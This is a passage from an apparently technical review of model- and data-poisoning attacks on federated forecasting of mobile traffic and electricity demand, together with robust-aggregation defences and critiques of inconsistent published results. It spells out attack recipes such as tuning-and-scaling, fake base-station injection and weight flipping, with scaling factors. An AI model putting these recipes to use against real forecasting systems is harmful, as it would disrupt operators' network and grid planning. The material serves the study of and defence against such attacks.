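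Checking updates on trusted data works only if those data resemble the clients' data. If the trusted series came from an office district, the server would give a suburban client's honest update too little weight. If it was recorded in summer, the server would miss an attack on forecasts for winter evenings. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions two published defences that use trusted data, Zeno and FLShield, and states that such methods degrade severely when attackers change their behaviour from round to round.

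FLTrust uses trusted data for training instead. In each round, the server trains on a small clean dataset to get its own update, $\Delta_0$. It then gives each client a trust score:

$$S_k=\max\left(0,\frac{\langle\Delta_k,\Delta_0\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. The score is 1 if they point the same way, 0.5 at an angle of 60 degrees, and 0 at 90 degrees or more. The server rescales all client updates to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them, weighted by trust. In the example, the attacker's update points the wrong way and gets no weight.

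FLTrust does not need an honest majority, but it depends heavily on the server's dataset. Suppose the optimum is 1 for every honest client and 0.9 for the server's data. As $w$ approaches 0.9, the server's update shrinks towards zero, and the client updates shrink with it because FLTrust rescales them to the same size. Training stops at 0.9, and the forecasts stay 10% too low even without an attack.

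### Sampling can give attackers a majority

With Zheng and Li's default of 20 attackers among 100 base stations, the ten stations drawn in a round include two attackers on average, which the median can easily withstand. But the number varies, and the chance of drawing at least five is

$$P(X\ge5)=\sum_{k=5}^{10}\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{80}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}\approx0.025$$

Over 100 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is $1-(1-0.0255)^{100}$, or about 92%. The other rules reach their limits sooner.

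| Rule, with ten clients per round | Attackers that break its assumption | Chance in one round | Chance in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | 2.5% | 92% |
| Krum | 4 | 11% | over 99.9% |
| Trimmed mean, two values from each end | 3 | 32% | over 99.9% |

An attack does not always succeed when an assumption fails. For example, Krum may still select an honest update, and later honest rounds may repair the damage. If the bad round is the last one, which has a 2.5% chance of happening with the median, no later round can repair the damage.

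Larger samples reduce the risk. If the server draws more than 40 of the 100 stations, the 20 attackers can never make up half of the sample. Norm clipping also limits the harm, since with $M=0.2$ a round with five attackers among ten clients lowers $w$ only from 0.8 to 0.75.

### Honest clients that look like outliers

Rules that compare clients rely on honest updates being similar, but in forecasting they differ with location, season and habit. Suppose that five honest clients have their optimum at 0.9, four have it at 1.1, and a tenth, malicious client sends −8.9. With $f=1$, Krum excludes the attacker but always selects an update from the group of five, because its members have more close neighbours. The model settles at 0.9, which is 0.2 too low for the other four clients. The average of all nine honest updates would be only 0.11 too low for them.

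*LOGSAFE* (Nguyen, An and colleagues, 2024) argues that false updates are harder to detect with time series than with images. Clients' image classifiers tend to learn similar features for each category, so a false update stands out. Forecasting clients may each follow a different pattern, especially early in training, so a false update can be as close to an honest one as two honest updates are to each other.

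Seasonal changes make it harder to judge a client by its past updates. When the weather turns cold, homes with electric heating may send updates that differ from their earlier ones and from those of homes with gas heating. The server would need trusted data from a similar home in similar weather to confirm that these updates are honest.

### LOGSAFE compares forecasts

LOGSAFE checks what each client's model predicts and ignores how its parameters compare with others. The server needs a small set of clean time series. In each round, it does the following:

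1. It runs every client's model on the clean series and records the forecasts.
2. It describes each model's forecasts in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about values over time. The experiments use upper and lower bounds for each forecast step.
3. It groups clients with similar bounds, averages the bounds within each group, and takes the median across the groups.
4. It scores each client by the share of its forecast steps that stay within these common bounds, averaged over all rounds in which the client has taken part.
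5. It excludes clients whose score is below a fraction $\gamma$ of the highest score and combines the remaining updates.

Suppose three groups of clients forecast traffic volumes of 100–400, 120–420 and 900–1,000 for 18:00. The common range runs from the median lower bound, 120, to the median upper bound, 420. A model that forecasts 950 fails the check for that hour. A model from the first group that forecasts 110 also fails, but it can make up for that at other hours. Each group counts once in the median, however many clients it has, so a large group of attackers with similar forecasts gains nothing from its size.

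Nguyen and colleagues tested LOGSAFE on two forecasting tasks. The first uses measurements from three mobile base stations in Barcelona, divided among 30 clients. The second uses hourly highway traffic from 15 US states, with 100 clients, and forecasts the next 24 hours from the previous five days. The server drew half the clients in each round unless stated otherwise.

The table shows the MSE on the highway data for different shares of attackers. RFA uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them to their median length and adds noise.

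| Defence | 5% attackers | 30% attackers | 50% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGSAFE | 0.0014 | 0.0011 | 0.0019 |
| RFA | 0.0045 | 0.0037 | 0.0069 |
| Krum | 0.0268 | 0.0031 | 0.0065 |
| FLAME | 0.0095 | 0.0153 | 5.844 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.1347 | 7.730 | 18.05 |

Nguyen and colleagues describe these attacks as backdoors, but their figures for 20% attackers largely match their figures elsewhere for random updates. Random updates differ from one another, so the resulting forecasts may fall into many small groups. The low error at 50% is therefore weaker evidence that the defence works against attackers who cooperate. In a separate test, attackers who knew about the defence trained their models to satisfy the common bounds. With 50% attackers, LOGSAFE's MSE rose from 0.0019 to 0.0026. To pass the check, the attackers had to make their forecasts more like the honest ones.

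In targeted attacks, malicious clients trained on traffic values flipped to the opposite extreme, and some also scaled or constrained their updates. Against plain target flipping on the highway data, LOGSAFE had an MSE of 0.0014, 89% lower than the 0.0126 of RFA, the next best method. The paper's claimed best-case reduction of 93.27% does not follow from its table. Its statement that LOGSAFE always had the lowest error is also wrong. With 5% attackers on the base-station data, for example, Multi-Krum had an MSE of 0.0044 and LOGSAFE 0.0047.

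Some of the comparisons are unreliable. On the base-station data, seven of the eight rival defences have exactly the same MSE under random updates with client sampling as under targeted attack, which suggests a copying error. Nguyen and colleagues also set up one rival defence for a single malicious client per round, although many of their tests had more.

The LOGSAFE experiments did not include FLTrust, which also relies on clean data at the server. The paper says that LOGSAFE's clean data need no labels, but this matters little in forecasting, where the next measurement is the label. A server with a long enough clean series could measure each model's error directly, and the experiments do not show whether LOGSAFE works better than doing so.

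The bounds are also crude, so a model that forecasts evening demand 10% too low would probably stay within them at most hours. The server has to choose $\gamma$, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend a value between the expected share of attackers and 0.5. They used 0.2 for the highway data and 0.5 for the base stations. Deriving one set of bounds takes only about 0.003 seconds.

### What broader tests found

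The *SoK* benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues tests FLTrust and 16 other defences, but only on image classification. The first two columns of the table show accuracy on handwritten digits, averaged over model-poisoning attacks and two training algorithms. The last column shows accuracy on small photographs, averaged over all settings. DnC, the only defence in the table not yet introduced, finds the direction in which updates vary most and drops the updates furthest out along it.

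| Defence | Digits, similar clients | Digits, differing clients | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 73.2% | 51.8% | 57.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 73.9% | 44.3% | 61.8% |
| Krum | 71.2% | 45.7% | 60.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 67.9% | 46.5% | 64.6% |
| Median | 88.9% | 56.0% | 68.8% |
| FLAME | 90.2% | 63.0% | 67.4% |
| DnC | 96.4% | 70.3% | 69.8% |
| FLTrust | 94.4% | 89.6% | 72.0% |

When clients held different digits, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging. Only FLTrust kept most of its accuracy, but it had the advantage of clean server data from the same distribution as the clients' data. A utility would have to collect readings from every type of household to match that.

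The ranking of defences changes when attackers plant backdoors by corrupting data. On photographs, these attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time under plain averaging, 46.3% under FLTrust and 9.0% under Krum. Having the best score against model poisoning is therefore not enough reason to choose a defence when the type of attack is unknown.

The benchmark also measured running time. Krum, the median and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as averaging, and DnC took 735 times as long. DeepSight, which inspects each client's network and its outputs, took 1,710,000 times as long. Averaging is so fast that the smaller multiples may not matter, but DeepSight could delay every round.

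All clients took part in every round of the benchmark, so these results do not cover the sampling problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also note that research has focused on clients with different mixes of categories or different amounts of data. Differences in the inputs, which matter more in forecasting, have received less attention.

*FLAegis* describes a two-stage defence. In the first stage, the server applies a time-series method to the list of parameters in each client's model. It sorts the parameter values into 45 bands, replaces each value with the symbol of its band, and compares the resulting strings. If the clients fall into more than one group, it divides them in two and excludes the smaller group. In the second stage, it sets each parameter to the value around which the remaining clients' values are most concentrated, so that any attacker it failed to exclude has little effect.

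Mármol Campos and colleagues tested this on handwritten characters, with the same 50 clients in every round. Accuracy was mostly about 83%, even when 40% of clients were attackers, compared with 84.5% for plain averaging without an attack. When 40% of clients were attackers who copied an honest client's update, accuracy was 81.5% with the second stage and 59.2% without it.

The first stage often excluded honest clients. When there were no attackers, it wrongly flagged 18% to 24% of clients. On handwriting data, this reduced accuracy only slightly. In electricity forecasting, the smaller, excluded group might be the homes with solar panels, and a model trained without them could fail for those homes.

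EnCAgg tries to keep more of these unusual clients. The server must know of at least two honest clients. It reduces the updates to the two dimensions in which they vary most, then groups those that lie close together, using the distance between two known honest clients as a guide. It sets isolated updates aside to check again. A small neural network generates artificial updates around the honest group, and the server accepts an isolated update if the artificial ones connect it to that group. The server discards the artificial updates before averaging.

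Zhang, Yang and colleagues designed EnCAgg for attackers who behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust. They report that it outperformed the other defenses they tested on digits, photographs and news recommendation. A network operator could plausibly use its own base stations as the known honest clients that EnCAgg requires, but at least two would have to take part in every round, and they would have to be typical of the rest.

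Of these newer defences, only LOGSAFE was tested on regression.

### Checking updates that the server cannot see

All these defences inspect individual updates, and LOGSAFE also runs each client's model. Secure aggregation prevents this because the server receives only the sum of the updates, which would be −8.0 in the ten-client example. That sum might indicate an attack, but it would also result if all ten clients had sent −0.8. The server cannot use it to find the median or remove one client's update.

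The server can still test the new global model on trusted data and cancel the round if the error jumps. This preserves privacy but also discards the round's honest updates. In Zheng and Li's set-up, most rounds include an attacker, so persistent attackers could block most of the training.

A compromise is to divide the clients into small groups, apply secure aggregation within each group, and take the median of the groups' averages. The server then sees only group totals, but one attacker can spoil a whole group. If all 100 clients take part, 20 of them malicious, the expected share of spoiled groups depends on group size:

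| Clients per group | Groups with at least one attacker |
|---|---|
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 68% |

Only pairs guarantee a majority of clean groups, since 20 attackers can spoil at most 20 of the 50 pairs. But pairs offer the least privacy, since anyone who knows one update can work out the other. Bucketing, a similar method in the *SoK* benchmark, averages small groups of updates and then applies Krum. It had the lowest average accuracy of all 17 defences against model poisoning, at 38.5% on digits. Bucketing was designed to handle differences between clients rather than to hide updates, but its grouping carries the same risk.

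RFA is easier to combine with secure aggregation because the server can find the geometric median through a series of weighted averages. The server starts with a guess and sends it to the clients. Each client weights its update by the inverse of its distance from the guess, and secure aggregation adds up the weighted updates and the weights. The server divides the first sum by the second to get the next guess. In the ten-client example, the first guess is the plain mean, −0.8, and the next three are −0.01, 0.088 and 0.099, close to the honest value of +0.1.

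Each new guess requires another exchange with every client, so three guesses roughly triple the communication in a round. The clients also compute their own weights, and a malicious client could claim far too large a weight. Nguyen and colleagues note that RFA works "without revealing individual contributions". On the highway data, its results were often the closest to LOGSAFE's, but they do not cover attackers who lie about their weights.

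Cryptography can enforce some checks. A client could attach a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is within a size limit, without revealing anything else about the update. Producing the proof would take extra computing time, which would be a burden for a small energy controller. The proof would also protect only as well as norm clipping, which in the earlier example still left forecasts 4% too low.

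Several servers could run Krum together if each held only a random-looking share of every update. They would need to compute the distance between every pair of updates without revealing the updates, which takes much more computation and communication than running Krum on readable updates. If the servers pooled their shares, they could read the updates. A single server could instead run any of the checks inside a trusted execution environment, but the clients would then have to trust the processor's maker and verify which program runs on it.

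## Injected updates in mobile traffic forecasts

Mobile operators forecast the traffic at each base station so they can shift capacity before a cell becomes congested. In 2022, Zheng and Li published what they describe as the first systematic study of poisoning in such forecasts. They tested one model-poisoning attack against plain averaging, three robust rules and a check on update size. The results ranged from no measurable damage to errors in the billions, depending on the defence and the data.

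Each malicious station knows only its own traffic records and the global model, and does not coordinate with other attackers. Zheng and Li rule out collusion because it would require extra communication and delay the attackers' replies, which might lead to detection. The attackers therefore cannot use the optimised attacks that start from the honest clients' updates.

### Reversing the last global change

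When the server selects a malicious station, the station builds its update in three steps:

1. It loads the previous global model, $w_{t-1}$, instead of the current one.
2. It trains that model for one epoch on its own records to raise the MSE, at a tenth of the honest clients' learning rate. The result is $\tilde w$.
3. It sends $\gamma(\tilde w-w_t)$, where $\gamma$ is a large scaling factor.

Zheng and Li call this method "tuning-and-scaling". It adds the training in step 2 to the history attack. All attackers start from the same old model, so they push in a similar direction without communicating. The training makes the model worse and disguises the reversal, which the server could otherwise recognise by comparing the update with its own last change.

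Suppose an honest round has just raised $w$ from 0.8 to 0.9 in the ten-client example. The attacker resets $w$ to 0.8 and takes a small training step in the wrong direction, to 0.79. This is 0.11 below the current value, so with $\gamma=1{,}000$ the attacker sends −110. The nine honest clients send +0.05 each. As a result, $w$ falls to about −10 and the MSE rises to about 122. The training step accounts for only about a tenth of the false update, and the scaling factor causes nearly all the damage.

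Zheng and Li set the factor $\gamma$ to 1,000, or to 2,000 in one case. Factors this large can make the false updates grow exponentially from round to round, so Zheng and Li suggest capping an update's length at a random number between 10,000 and 1,000,000.

### Errors in the billions

Zheng and Li used Telecom Italia's records of text messages, calls and internet use in Milan and the province of Trentino, and treated each grid square in the records as a base station. From each area they took 100 squares at random, treated 20 as malicious, and kept the last seven days of data for testing. The server drew ten stations in each of 100 rounds to train a recurrent network.

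The table shows the MSE on the test data. All rows except the first are under attack.

| Server's rule | Milan, SMS | Milan, calls | Milan, internet | Trentino, SMS | Trentino, calls | Trentino, internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 0.3744 | 0.0776 | 0.1096 | 2.2287 | 1.6048 | 4.7988 |
| FedAvg | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁹ | 5.4 × 10⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁹ |
| Multi-Krum | 8.9 × 10⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁸ | 5.5 × 10⁶ |
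| Trimmed mean | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁴ |
| Median | 2.4 × 10⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁵ | 8.7 × 10⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁵ |
| Size check | 0.4933 | 0.3408 | 0.1562 | 3.1436 | 1.8120 | 4.5572 |
| Size check and Multi-Krum | 0.4342 | 0.0816 | 0.1158 | 4.2458 | 1.7817 | 5.1978 |
| Size check and trimmed mean | 0.4422 | 0.0897 | 0.1248 | 3.8271 | 1.6054 | 5.2416 |
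| Size check and median | 0.4348 | 0.0881 | 0.1230 | 4.2736 | 1.6902 | 5.4982 |

Zheng and Li give no unit for these errors, so the ratios are easier to interpret than the raw figures. For text messages in Milan, the RMSE under plain averaging rose from 0.61 to about 40,000, a factor of roughly 65,000. At that ratio, a station's forecasts that normally missed by 60 messages an hour would miss by about four million. The MAE was 39,545, almost the same as the RMSE, so nearly every forecast was wrong by a similar amount.

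No operator would mistake such output for a forecast, so the attack would disable the forecasting service until the operator restored an older model or switched to a simple rule, such as repeating last week's traffic. The attack could do more harm if software acted on the forecasts without checking them, for example by sending all spare capacity to one cell.

Zheng and Li also attacked FedDA, a version of federated averaging (FedAvg) that groups similar stations and weights their models. Its MSE ended 3 to 1,900 times as high as that of FedAvg, depending on the data, but the difference matters little because neither model was usable.

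The robust rules reduced the error in most cases, but the forecasts were still useless. On Milan's internet traffic, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean ended with higher errors than plain averaging. Zheng and Li blame the random draw of stations, which will very probably include five or more attackers in at least one of the 100 rounds, though on average only two or three rounds have that many. If their explanation is right, the honest training after those few rounds did not repair the network, although it would have repaired the one-parameter model.

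Multi-Krum is also weak against this attack because a false update with close neighbours can get a good score. The attackers' updates lie close together because they all start from the same old model. Zheng and Li therefore doubt that setting Multi-Krum to allow for three attackers instead of two would be enough.

### A limit on the length of updates

Zheng and Li's own defence compares the lengths of the updates in each round. The server computes the median length, $\mu$, and the median distance of the lengths from $\mu$, $\sigma$. No update should be longer than $40\mu$ or longer than $\mu+400\sigma$. They chose 40 and 400 so that updates always passed when there were no attackers. The thresholds adapt to each round, unlike the fixed limit in norm clipping.

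These limits are loose. In the non-IID version of the ten-client example, honest clients send +0.05 or +0.15. If one of the clients that would have sent +0.05 is malicious, the median length is 0.15, so the server accepts a false update of up to $40\times0.15=6$. Sending −6 would lower $w$ from 0.8 to about 0.3.

The attackers in the experiment scaled their updates to about ten times the length of the last global change, or to that length plus about one, whichever was shorter. These updates passed the check every time. Longer updates might have passed too, so the measured damage may be less than the maximum possible under the check.

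On Milan's text messages, the size check alone held the MSE to 0.4933, 32% above the attack-free level. Adding a robust rule lowered it to between 0.4342 and 0.4422, or 16% to 18% above that level. The RMSE was 15% higher than without an attack when only the size check was used, and 8% to 9% higher with both defences. An operator could easily attribute this loss of accuracy to unusual traffic, and it would last as long as the attack did.

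Combining the size check with Multi-Krum mattered most for forecasts of calls in Milan. The MSE of these forecasts was more than four times the attack-free level with the size check alone, but only 5% above it when the server also used Multi-Krum. Zheng and Li found that the error on Milan's data kept rising with the number of attackers if the server only checked sizes, and that adding Multi-Krum made the model more stable. Multi-Krum removes the false updates in most rounds, and the size check limits the harm in the rest.

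In Trentino, adding a robust rule to the size check often increased the error. The MSE for text messages was 41% above the attack-free level with the size check alone, and 72% to 92% above it with a robust rule added. For internet traffic, the MSE was 5% below the attack-free level with the size check alone, and 8% to 15% above it with the combinations. Zheng and Li suspect that the robust rules discarded useful information from honest stations. They did not run these rules without attackers, so their results don't show how much of the added error came from the defence and how much from the attack. Their summary figure, an increase of about 20% despite both defences, is close to the Milan results but far too low for text messages in Trentino.

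A size check also does not stop attackers who can succeed with small updates. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attacker who keeps their model within a small distance of the previous global model.

### Altered records in centralised training

Zheng and Li tested their data-poisoning attack in centralised training, where 20 of the 100 stations altered their readings by up to 20% of their traffic range. The table shows the MSE of the recurrent network.

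| Training | Milan, SMS | Milan, calls | Milan, internet | Trentino, SMS | Trentino, calls | Trentino, internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.3171 | 0.0653 | 0.1083 | 2.0080 | 0.6717 | 3.8454 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.5802 | 0.1624 | 0.3681 | 3.5960 | 1.1395 | 6.4016 |
| Removing points far from the mean | 0.6428 | 0.1681 | 0.2391 | 6.1865 | 2.6180 | 8.8121 |
| Adding random noise | 0.5463 | 0.1235 | 0.3487 | 3.9502 | 1.1584 | 6.3162 |
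| Removing jagged series | 0.3392 | 0.0902 | 0.1373 | 2.4320 | 1.5373 | 3.1065 |

For Milan's text messages, the MSE rose from 0.3171 to 0.5802, an 83% increase. Across the six series, the increase ranged from 66% to 240%. The MSE of a second network, which adds a convolutional layer, rose less on Trentino's calls and internet traffic, by 28% and 44%. The attackers did not need to know which network the server used. When they designed their alterations on the convolutional network and the server trained the plain recurrent one, the MSE for Milan's text messages was 0.6130, slightly higher than when they designed them on the server's network.

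Removing records far from the average made the forecasts worse than using no defence in five of the six cases. The altered records were not unusually far from the average, so the server threw out many genuine ones. Zheng and Li had more success with a defence based on how traffic changes from hour to hour. They added up the jumps between neighbouring values in each training example, including the jump to the target, and dropped the examples with the largest totals.

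If a station records 200, 210, 205 and 220 units in successive hours, the jumps between readings add up to 30. An attacker who can change each value by 100 might submit 300, 110, 305 and 120, whose jumps add up to 570. This defence reduced the MSE for Milan's text messages to 0.3392, 7% above the attack-free level. On Trentino's calls, the error was higher with the defence than without one. On Trentino's internet traffic, the error was lower than in attack-free training, perhaps because the original records contain outliers. Zheng and Li did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, for instance by raising several readings in a row by the same amount, which would add few large jumps.

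It is tempting to set the increase of 83% from false records beside the factor of four billion from false updates, but the two experiments differ in almost everything else:

- The data poisoners had a fixed limit on how far they could change each value. The model poisoners had no comparable limit until the server introduced the size check.
- All altered records went into one pooled training set. In the federated experiment, the server averaged the updates of ten stations per round, two of them malicious on average.
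- Even without an attack, pooled training gave a lower MSE than FedAvg, 0.3171 instead of 0.3744.

Once the server limits the length of updates, false updates no longer do more damage than false records. They raised the MSE for Milan's text messages by 32% under this limit, compared with 83% for false records without a defence. A fair comparison would put both attackers into the same federated system, with the same stations and rounds, and let the data poisoners train honestly on their altered records. The pooled defence would also have to run somewhere other than the server, which does not see the records it is meant to filter.

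### Fake base stations

Zhang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for attackers to take over genuine base stations. Their attacker adds fake ones instead. A fake station has no traffic data and does not know the aggregation rule or the other stations' models. It needs only the current global model, $w_t$, and a base model, $w'$, towards which it tries to pull the global model. It uploads

$$\tilde w=\eta w'+(1-\eta)w_t$$

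where $\eta$ sets the strength of the attack. Subtracting $w_t$ gives the update $\eta(w'-w_t)$, which has the same form as in MPAF, Cao and Gong's earlier attack with fake clients. The attack, called fake traffic injection, differs mainly in its smaller scaling factor and in a procedure for choosing that factor.

The procedure starts with $\eta=10$. It measures how far the false model is from the global one, and raises $\eta$ if this distance has grown since the last measurement. Each increase is half the previous one. But the distance is $\eta$ times the gap between the two models, so it grows whenever $\eta$ does. As published, the procedure raises $\eta$ from 10 to 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and ends near 20, whatever defence the server uses. No step makes the fake updates resemble genuine ones, although Zhang and colleagues say the server cannot tell them apart.

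Plain averaging collapses because, with $\eta$ near 20, the attack makes the global model overshoot the base model $w'$. If 20 fake stations join 100 genuine ones, they make up a sixth of the average and together move the global model by $20/6\approx3.3$ times its distance from $w'$. The global model ends up on the other side of $w'$, more than twice as far away as it started, and overshoots again in the next round.

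The fake updates would probably also be easy to spot. In the ten-client example, if the base model is $w'=0$ and the global model is 0.9, a fake client would send −18 while honest clients send +0.05, so its update would be 360 times as large as theirs. The size check by Zheng and Li allows updates up to 40 times the median size. Zhang and colleagues did not test that check.

### How GLID weighs the stations

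The same paper proposes a defence, global-local inconsistency detection (GLID). For each parameter, the server computes the mean and standard deviation of the values it receives. It sets bounds three standard deviations either side of the mean, converts them into percentiles, and ignores values outside them. It gives the remaining values more weight the closer they are to the mean.

Including the false values in the mean and standard deviation weakens the test. Suppose two of the ten clients send −8.9 and eight send +0.1. The mean is −1.7 and the standard deviation is 3.6, so the false values are only two standard deviations from the mean and pass. The honest updates are closer to the mean, so each gets four times the weight of a false one. The combined update is then about −0.43, which lowers $w$ from 0.8 to 0.37. Plain averaging would lower it to −0.9, and the median would raise it to 0.9.

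Sending a larger number would not get these two attackers caught, because the standard deviation would grow in proportion. In general, if a share $p$ of the stations send the same false value, that value lies at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations from the mean. For 20 fake stations among 120, the limit is 2.2. A group can exceed three standard deviations only if it makes up less than 10% of the stations.

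### The results and their inconsistencies

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on internet traffic from 100 squares in Milan, with fake stations at 20%, and compared it with five earlier attacks. They report every error above 100 as 100. The table gives the MSE. "Trim" is an optimised attack by Fang, Cao and colleagues, and "tuning" is a rerun of Zheng and Li's attack.

| Server's rule | No attack | Trim | History | Random | MPAF | Tuning | Fake traffic injection |
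|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.086 | 100+ | 100+ | 100+ | 100+ | 0.294 | 100+ |
| Median | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.095 | 100+ |
| Trimmed mean | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.106 | 100+ |
| Krum | 0.091 | 0.093 | 100+ | 0.094 | 100+ | 0.094 | 100+ |
| FoolsGold | 0.095 | 100+ | 100+ | 100+ | 100+ | 0.607 | 100+ |
| FABA | 0.089 | 100+ | 100+ | 100+ | 100+ | 0.249 | 100+ |
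| FLTrust | 0.094 | 0.092 | 100+ | 0.094 | 100+ | 1.208 | 100+ |
| FLAIR | 0.094 | 0.088 | 100+ | 100+ | 100+ | 0.096 | 100+ |
| GLID | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.086 | 27.528 |

FoolsGold reduces the weight of stations whose updates are similar, FABA drops the models furthest from the mean, and FLAIR checks for stations whose updates keep changing direction. In these figures, no established defence works against fake traffic injection. GLID also fails against it, though it works against all the other attacks.

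In the table, MPAF has no effect on the median, while fake traffic injection drives the median's error past 100. This difference is hard to explain, because both attacks push each parameter towards a base model and differ mainly in scale, which hardly affects a median. With similar base models, they should do about the same damage. Zhang and colleagues do not describe sampling stations in each round, so an unlucky sample does not explain the median's failure either.

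Further tests against the median varied the share of attackers. Fake traffic injection gave an MSE of 0.089 with 5% attackers and 0.104 with 10%. At 30%, three of the other five attacks also pushed the MSE above 100. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system breaks down at around 20%, well below the majority that attackers should need to control a median.

The error measures also have a problem. The MSE can never be smaller than the square of the MAE. For GLID under fake traffic injection, the paper reports an MAE of 72.383, which requires an MSE of at least 5,239, but it reports an MSE of 27.528. Every uncapped MAE above 0.5 in the paper's tables has the same problem. The two measures may refer to data on different scales, but the paper does not say so. Zhang and colleagues credit GLID with keeping the errors below 100. Even if the figures are correct, the MAE was about 340 times its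 attack-free value, which is too high for any operator to use the forecasts.

The rerun of the tuning attack produced an MSE of 0.294 under plain averaging, whereas Zheng and Li reported 3.5 × 10⁷ for internet traffic in the same city, using a scaling factor of the same order. Zhang and colleagues question the attack's effectiveness because of the low errors, but do not discuss the earlier result. Without an explanation for the gap, the table cannot show that fake traffic injection is the stronger attack.

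FLTrust may also have been at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues mention its trust scores but not its rescaling of client updates, which should weaken any attack that relies on large updates. If they left out the rescaling, that could explain why FLTrust collapsed under the history attack and MPAF.

GLID's effectiveness also depends on its settings. With limits based on quartiles instead of standard deviations, the MSE under fake traffic injection again exceeded 100. When the server used fixed percentiles and ignored only the lowest 10% of values, four of the five earlier attacks also succeeded. Ignoring the lowest 20% stopped them. Since 20% of the stations were malicious, choosing the right setting required knowing the number of attackers, which GLID was supposed to make unnecessary.

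*Securing Distributed Network Digital Twin Systems Against Model Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents the same attack and defence for "digital twins", virtual copies of a network that operators use to plan and test changes. In the first of the paper's two training stages, nearly every uncapped MAE is exactly 0.070 higher than in the earlier paper, and nearly every MSE is exactly 0.020 higher. Separate training runs would not normally differ by a constant amount across nine defences and six attacks, so the paper adds no independent evidence.

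### Whether fake stations need less access

Zhang and colleagues argue that their attack is more practical than Zheng and Li's because it requires less knowledge and no control over genuine stations. It does require less knowledge, since both attackers need the global model but a fake station needs no traffic records. The difference is small, though, because Zheng and Li's attacker uses its records only for the brief training in step 2, and could skip that step and still send a harmful update.

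The claim about access is weaker. Zhang and colleagues write that attackers can create fake stations cheaply with open-source software or emulators. The three tools they cite run Android on a computer, which would help someone imitate many phones but does not show that a network would accept a fake base station. To take part in training, a fake station has to register with the operator's server, and an operator normally knows which base stations it has built.

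The fake stations also have to act together, because they all pull towards the same base model. This is easy if one attacker runs them all, whereas Zheng and Li's attackers need no contact with each other. An operator that lets outside companies connect small indoor cells might be more exposed to fake stations, while one that owns all its equipment has more reason to worry about intruders or dishonest staff at genuine stations.

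### Training without waiting for every station

*Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Ma, Yang and Jiao, 2025) combines protection against malicious clients with differential privacy. The server updates the global model as soon as a set number of clients have replied, so slow clients do not delay the rest.

A penalty in the training objective limits each client's influence. For every parameter, the server moves its own value a fixed step towards each client's, so a client that sends −110 has the same effect through this penalty as one that sends −1. With steps of 0.01 in the ten-client example, nine honest clients above the current $w$ would raise it by 0.09, and an attacker below it would lower it by 0.01.

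For privacy, each client adds random noise to the inputs of its training examples but not to the targets. Each hour's reading is also the target of one example, so it still enters training once without noise. The method adjusts the amount of noise during training, within a privacy budget that the operator sets.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on the Milan data with different shares of malicious clients. The errors are on a different scale from those in the studies above, so only the relative changes are comparable.

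| Malicious clients | RMSE, one hour ahead | RMSE, 24 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68 | 87.95 |
| 10% | 55.52 | 96.03 |
| 30% | 59.10 | 105.21 |

With 30% malicious clients, the RMSE rose by 6% one hour ahead and by 20% one day ahead, equivalent to MSE increases of 13% and 43%. With 10% malicious clients, two earlier methods with a similar penalty had slightly higher errors, with RMSEs of 56.92 and 57.58 one hour ahead and about 97.5 one day ahead.

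Some of these differences may be chance. When Ma and colleagues changed only the privacy budget, the one-hour RMSE ranged from 54.99 to 61.45, which is a larger difference than they measured with 30% malicious clients. But for day-ahead forecasts, the range across budgets was 87.95 to 98.39, and the RMSE under attack was above it, at 105.21.

A larger gap in the evidence is that Ma and colleagues do not specify what the malicious clients sent in the experiment, saying only that such clients collude and send arbitrary messages. They also show no result for plain averaging under the same attack, so the small increases could mean that the defence works or that the attack was weak. When they separately calculate the amount of communication required, they treat malicious clients as if they took no part in training. If they did the same in the accuracy test, the table would show the effect of losing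 30% of the clients, not of false updates.

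## Injected updates in electricity demand forecasts

The best-documented attacks on electricity forecasts are simpler than those on mobile traffic. The malicious client trains its model normally, then flips the sign of some or all of the weights before sending them to the server, usually without increasing their magnitude.

Flipping the weights differs from reversing the update. Suppose the global parameter in the ten-client example is 0.9 and honest training would raise it to 0.95. A client that reverses its update sends −0.05, while one that flips its weight uploads −0.95, which amounts to an update of −1.85. The flipped weight therefore produces an update 37 times the size of the honest or reversed one, both of which shrink as training converges, so the ratio grows.

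Studies of electricity demand, or load, usually report the mean absolute percentage error:

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\hat y_i-y_i}{y_i}\right|$$

A forecast of 90 MW when demand is 100 MW has an error of 10%. If a model cannot forecast negative demand, its error is at most 100% when the forecast is too low but has no upper limit when the forecast is too high.

### An early study with an unclear attack

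Qureshi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *On the Performance Impact of Poisoning Attacks on Load Forecasting*, ran two poisoning attacks on federated load forecasting when most research on such attacks dealt with image classifiers. The abstract does not specify whether the attackers altered training data or model updates.

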